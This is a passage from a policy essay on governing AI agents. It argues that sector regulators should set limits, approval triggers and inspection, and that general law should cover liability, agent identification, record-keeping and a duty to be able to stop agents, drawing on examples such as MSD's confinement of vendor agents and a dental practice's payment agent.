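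Organisations can also stop many agents from crossing sectors. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents that come with outside software to that vendor's own system, because their behaviour across platforms may not have been fully tested. The dental practice could let the agent read invoices and start payments but give it no access to appointments or patient files. That restriction wouldn't have prevented the delay to the crown, but an approval trigger for withheld payments would have. A bank that thinks only about money going out could easily forget to set one.

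On balance, sector regulators should lead on limits, approval triggers and inspection, where knowledge of the work matters most. The case for general law is strongest for a few common rules: when an agent's act binds someone, who is liable for it, how an agent identifies itself, and what records its deployer keeps. A basic duty to limit an agent's actions and be able to stop it would also cover the retailer that no supervisor inspects. A bank that already meets an equivalent duty to its supervisor should be able to rely on that compliance. The general law would have to apply according to what an agent is permitted to do, because a law based on listed purposes would again leave out the payment agent.
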